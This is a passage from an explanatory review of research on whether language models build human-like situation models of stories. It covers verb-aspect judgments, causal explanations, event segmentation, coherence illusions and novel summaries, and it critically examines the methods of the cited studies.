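A verb's form can affect which events readers consider as possible causes. In the dishwashing story from *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, there is a loud noise several sentences after the one about Rob and the dishes. If Rob "was washing" the dishes, he might have made the noise by dropping a plate. If he "washed" them, Alisha's vase of flowers is the more likely cause. Earlier studies found that people keep an unfinished event in mind more readily than a finished one, and more often name it as the cause.

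The experiments used 16 stories and seven models, including GPT-4o. The first experiment tested whether the models understood the verb forms. For example, after a story about Lena on the stairs, the models judged whether a short phrase was true.

| The story says | Phrase | Expected answer | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
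| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |

A model that treated "was running" exactly like "ran" would get about 11% right in the third row and 12% in the fourth. The models did slightly better, so they used the verb form to some extent, but much less than people did.

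The models didn't have to remember the sentence, because the prompt repeated it just before the phrase. They also did badly on such sentences without a story, so the difficulty has more to do with the sentence's meaning than with its place in a story.

The expected answers are debatable, though. "Lena was running down the stairs" leaves open whether she reached the bottom, so "can't decide" was a defensible answer, and the experiment offered it as an option. People scored 61% and 71%, which suggests that they weren't sure of the answers. But only 9% of the models' responses were something other than "true" or "false", so this kind of caution doesn't explain most of their errors.

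In the second experiment, models completed a partial word, such as "AP___", that could form a word from the early event. Psychologists use this task to test which ideas are active in a person's mind. Models produced the word from the early event 52% of the time when tested just after that event and 39% when tested after the loud noise. The researchers take the drop as a sign that models don't keep the event in focus. The evidence on verb forms is less clear. The main text describes a roughly human pattern soon after the event, but the appendix gives a lower overall rate for unfinished events (41%) than for finished ones (49%).

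Finally, when asked to explain the noise, the models named the early event in an estimated 35% of answers if it was unfinished and 17% if it was finished. The verb form therefore influenced their explanations in the same direction as people's, and larger models came closer to people. But most models named the unfinished event less often than people did, and all of them named the finished event much less often than people, about a third of whom still chose it.

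Part of the gap for finished events may come from the grading. A language model graded the answers, with instructions to reject any that treated the early event as complete. If Rob had washed the dishes and a model answered that the stack of clean dishes had fallen over, the grader was supposed to mark the early event as not named. The researchers found close agreement between the grader and one person's coding, but that wouldn't reveal this problem if both followed the same rule. The rule would matter less for unfinished events, where the larger models did fairly well.

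### Where one event ends and another begins

People divide a continuous story into events, such as a train ride followed by a restaurant visit, and they broadly agree on the boundaries. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to copy out three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared its line breaks with the moments when many listeners had pressed a button to mark a new event in the same stories.

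In the shortest story, GPT-3 and the listeners' consensus disagreed on 25.5% of sentence breaks, meaning that only one of them marked the break as an event boundary. Their agreement was better than chance in all three stories. Over repeated runs, GPT-3 disagreed with the consensus on 26.1% of breaks, compared with 28.1% for the average listener.

However, this measure favours anyone who marks few boundaries. The published figures fit a story with 94 sentence breaks, of which GPT-3 marked 23 and the consensus 19, with nine in common. Random choices would have had about five in common, so the agreement is more than chance. But somebody who marked no boundaries would disagree with the consensus on only 19 breaks, or 20%, and would score better than both GPT-3 and the average listener, so the comparison with individual listeners shows little.

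A second measure, GPT-3's probability of starting a new line, avoids this problem. In the shortest story, it correlated at 0.31 to 0.37 with the share of listeners who pressed the button. In a longer story, the correlation was only about 0.1. The tasks also differed, because GPT-3 could use the text after a possible boundary, while the listeners had only what they had already heard, along with the speaker's pauses.

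Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, tested people and models under more similar conditions. Twenty people marked large events on printed memoir excerpts that had no paragraph breaks, and GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0 each divided the same text 20 times. When GPT-4's output had little or no randomness, individual readers agreed with its boundaries more than with other readers' boundaries. LLaMA 3.0 marked too many boundaries and agreed less with readers.

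Eleven people who had not placed any marks themselves then judged marks in the text. They were confident that GPT-4's boundaries were real but undecided about marks placed in the middle of events.

Models agree with people most closely on event boundaries, but this agreement shows little about whether models track causes. New events often begin with a change of time or place, which writers tend to mark with phrases like "the next morning". A model could find many boundaries from such phrases without connecting the events on either side. GPT-4 may also have seen the published memoir, with its paragraph breaks, during training.

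### Shared mistakes

A model that makes the same mistakes as people may process stories in a similar way. *When Context Misleads* tested ten models on short Dutch stories that contain a word such as "again". In one, Megan eats fruit at a hotel, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if she has already eaten one.

| What happened earlier | Does "again" make sense? | Surprisal at "apple" |
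|---|---|---|
| Megan ate a yellow apple but not a green apple | Yes | Lowest |
| Megan ate a yellow apple but not a green pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green apple | No | Second highest |
| Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green pear | No | Highest |

The third case produces what the researchers call a coherence illusion. The story mentions an apple, but Megan didn't eat it. Eye-tracking studies found that people read such sentences faster than when the story mentions no apple, and in one experiment people also rated the sentences as more acceptable. All ten models had lower surprisal in the third case than in the fourth. In the two models compared with the eye-tracking data, surprisal also predicted how long people looked at the critical words.

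One explanation is that both people and models retrieve earlier material by its similarity to the current word. Models also tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in their input, whether or not it's relevant.

The second and third cases are more informative about situation models. Each mentions one apple and one pear, but Megan ate the apple only in the second. Surprisal was lower in the second case, although the apple is further back in the text, so the models had used some information about which fruit she ate. They might have only linked the word "apple" to the nearby negation, without representing the whole scene. In similar stories with "too" instead of "again", the smaller Dutch models had about the same surprisal in both cases.

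The researchers also switched off 25 attention heads in a Dutch version of GPT-2, choosing those whose behaviour differed most between the third and fourth cases. Surprisal changed in the three cases where the story mentions an apple, but not in the fourth. These heads may help the model find earlier mentions of a word, including misleading ones.

A probe on the last layer identified the right case out of four with 71.9% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, and often confused the illusion with the coherent stories. This was its highest accuracy on the test stories at any point in training, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. The cases also differ in which fruit each clause names, so the probe may have detected matching words instead of coherence.

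*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) reports a more mixed result for illusions about time. People reading stories showed significant illusions in seven of ten combinations of illusion and perspective. For one illusion, which depends on how much happens during an interval, both people and models responded differently from a character's perspective than from the reader's. But from the reader's perspective, models leaned towards the busier interval, while people had no reliable preference.

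### Summaries of whole novels

Short test stories can't show how models handle a book. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another language model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described.

People's summaries covered the novels fairly evenly. Most models' summaries concentrated more on the endings, especially those from larger models and from models given the full text. On a scale from 0 at the start of a novel to 1 at its end, the average position of the chapters described was 0.54 for people and 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is modest, and these two models otherwise covered the books well. GPT 5.4 left out 17% of chapters and Gemini 24%, compared with 22% for people. The three smallest models left out more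 than 40%.

Hicke and colleagues also compared summaries with attention for one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. For each sentence the model wrote, they found the chapter that received the most attention. Across four novels, the sentence described that chapter 63% of the time. The figure was 86% to 95% for a novel with 17 chapters, depending on the prompt, but only 25% to 33% for one with 51. So this model seems to have more trouble attending to the right chapter in longer books, which may be one reason its summaries are worse.

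The extra weight on endings may be reasonable, since a novel's ending often resolves what came before. When people summarize or recall short stories, they tend to follow the main causal chain. Hicke and colleagues counted chapters without examining causes, so their results don't show whether models chose the events that matter most to the plot.

### Which differences suggest a missing situation model?

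A model may differ from people for reasons that have little to do with situation models. It may fail to use distant text, the task may measure something else, or the researchers may have tested a model that newer ones outperform.

| Difference from people | Trouble with distant text? | Effect of the task? | Limited to older models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence ratings hardly change after a contradiction | Possibly, since probes do worse by the story's end | Likely, since there are no human ratings to compare | Unclear, since all six models date from 2025 or earlier |
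| Surprisal is high when a story omits a routine cause | No, since there is nothing to remember | Likely, since surprisal measures prediction | Unclear, since the models date from 2023 or earlier |
| Models treat "was running" like "ran" | No, since the prompt repeats the sentence | Partly, since the story leaves the outcome open | Unclear, since the models date from 2024 or earlier |
| Models name an early cause less often | Possibly, since several sentences come in between | Partly, because of the grading rule | Possibly, since larger models came closer to people |
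| Summaries give more weight to endings | Possibly, since novels are very long | Possibly, since Wikipedia has its own style | No, since GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do it too |

Limited memory can also put people at a disadvantage, as it did in the stories about tidying a room, so a language model can beat them on such a test without having a better situation model.

The judgments about Lena are the best evidence that the models are missing something. People and models answered the same questions with the relevant sentence in front of them, and the gap between them was as wide as 53 percentage points. A reader who wrongly takes an event to be finished has the wrong situation in mind, and may then overlook that event as a cause. But the models made the same errors on single sentences, so they may be misreading a verb form rather than failing to connect events. Researchers could test this by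 replacing the verb form with a plain statement, such as "Rob hadn't finished the dishes when the noise came". If models then named Rob's dishes as often as people do, that would show they can make the causal link once they have the facts right.
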